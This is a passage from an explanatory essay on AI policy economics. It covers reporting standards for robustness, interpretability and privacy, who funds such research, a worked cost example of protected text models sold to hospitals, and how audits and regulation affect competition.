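Funders could change this at little expense by requiring each project to publish capability, accuracy under attack, results on a faithfulness test, epsilon and total cost for the same model, even if the project aimed to improve only one of them. Many projects would report poor figures or no privacy guarantee, but other researchers could then see which goals a new method had sacrificed.

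### Who pays

Research on these goals often benefits people who did not pay for it. If a company discovers a cheaper way to explain models and publishes it, its competitors can use it for free. The think tank CNAS (2025) therefore argues that the US government should fund research that companies have little commercial reason to pursue or publish, including work on robustness, reliability and interpretability.

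Public research can make a defence cheaper, but somebody still has to pay for using it. Suppose two companies sell text models to hospitals for £100 per thousand letters, and each spends £90 on computing. One adds the protections from the hospital example, which raise its computing costs by 25% to £112.50. At the old price it loses £12.50 on every thousand letters. If it raises the price, hospitals that can't tell the two products apart will buy the cheaper one. The company therefore loses either money or customers, even if every hospital would pay £15 more for protection it could verify.

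Audits, attested hardware and zero-knowledge proofs can help because they let buyers check what they are paying for. They help most when a failure would harm the buyer. A hospital has good reason to pay for a model that attackers can't easily mislead, since it may be liable for the model's mistakes. It has less reason to pay for the privacy of people whose records the seller used for training, because most of them are not its patients. A privacy failure harms people who take no part in the sale, so their protection depends more on the law.

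If a rule requires every seller to add the protections, neither company can undercut the other by leaving them out, and hospitals pay a higher price. A national health service could achieve much the same by refusing to buy unprotected models, provided it buys enough models to influence sellers. The rule has to require results that somebody can check, or sellers will meet it with cheap explanations that sound plausible and an epsilon too large to protect anyone.

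Such rules can also favour large companies. If an audit costs £1 million, it adds 10p to the cost of each answer for a company that sells 10 million answers, but a hundredth of a penny for one that sells 10 billion. A government that requires audits could limit this advantage by paying for shared test sets, concept labels and auditing software. The 2023 US plan warns that the benefits of AI will be unfairly distributed if only wealthy hospitals can use it. If only large sellers can afford the fixed cost of protection, poorer hospitals may have to choose between an expensive protected model and none.
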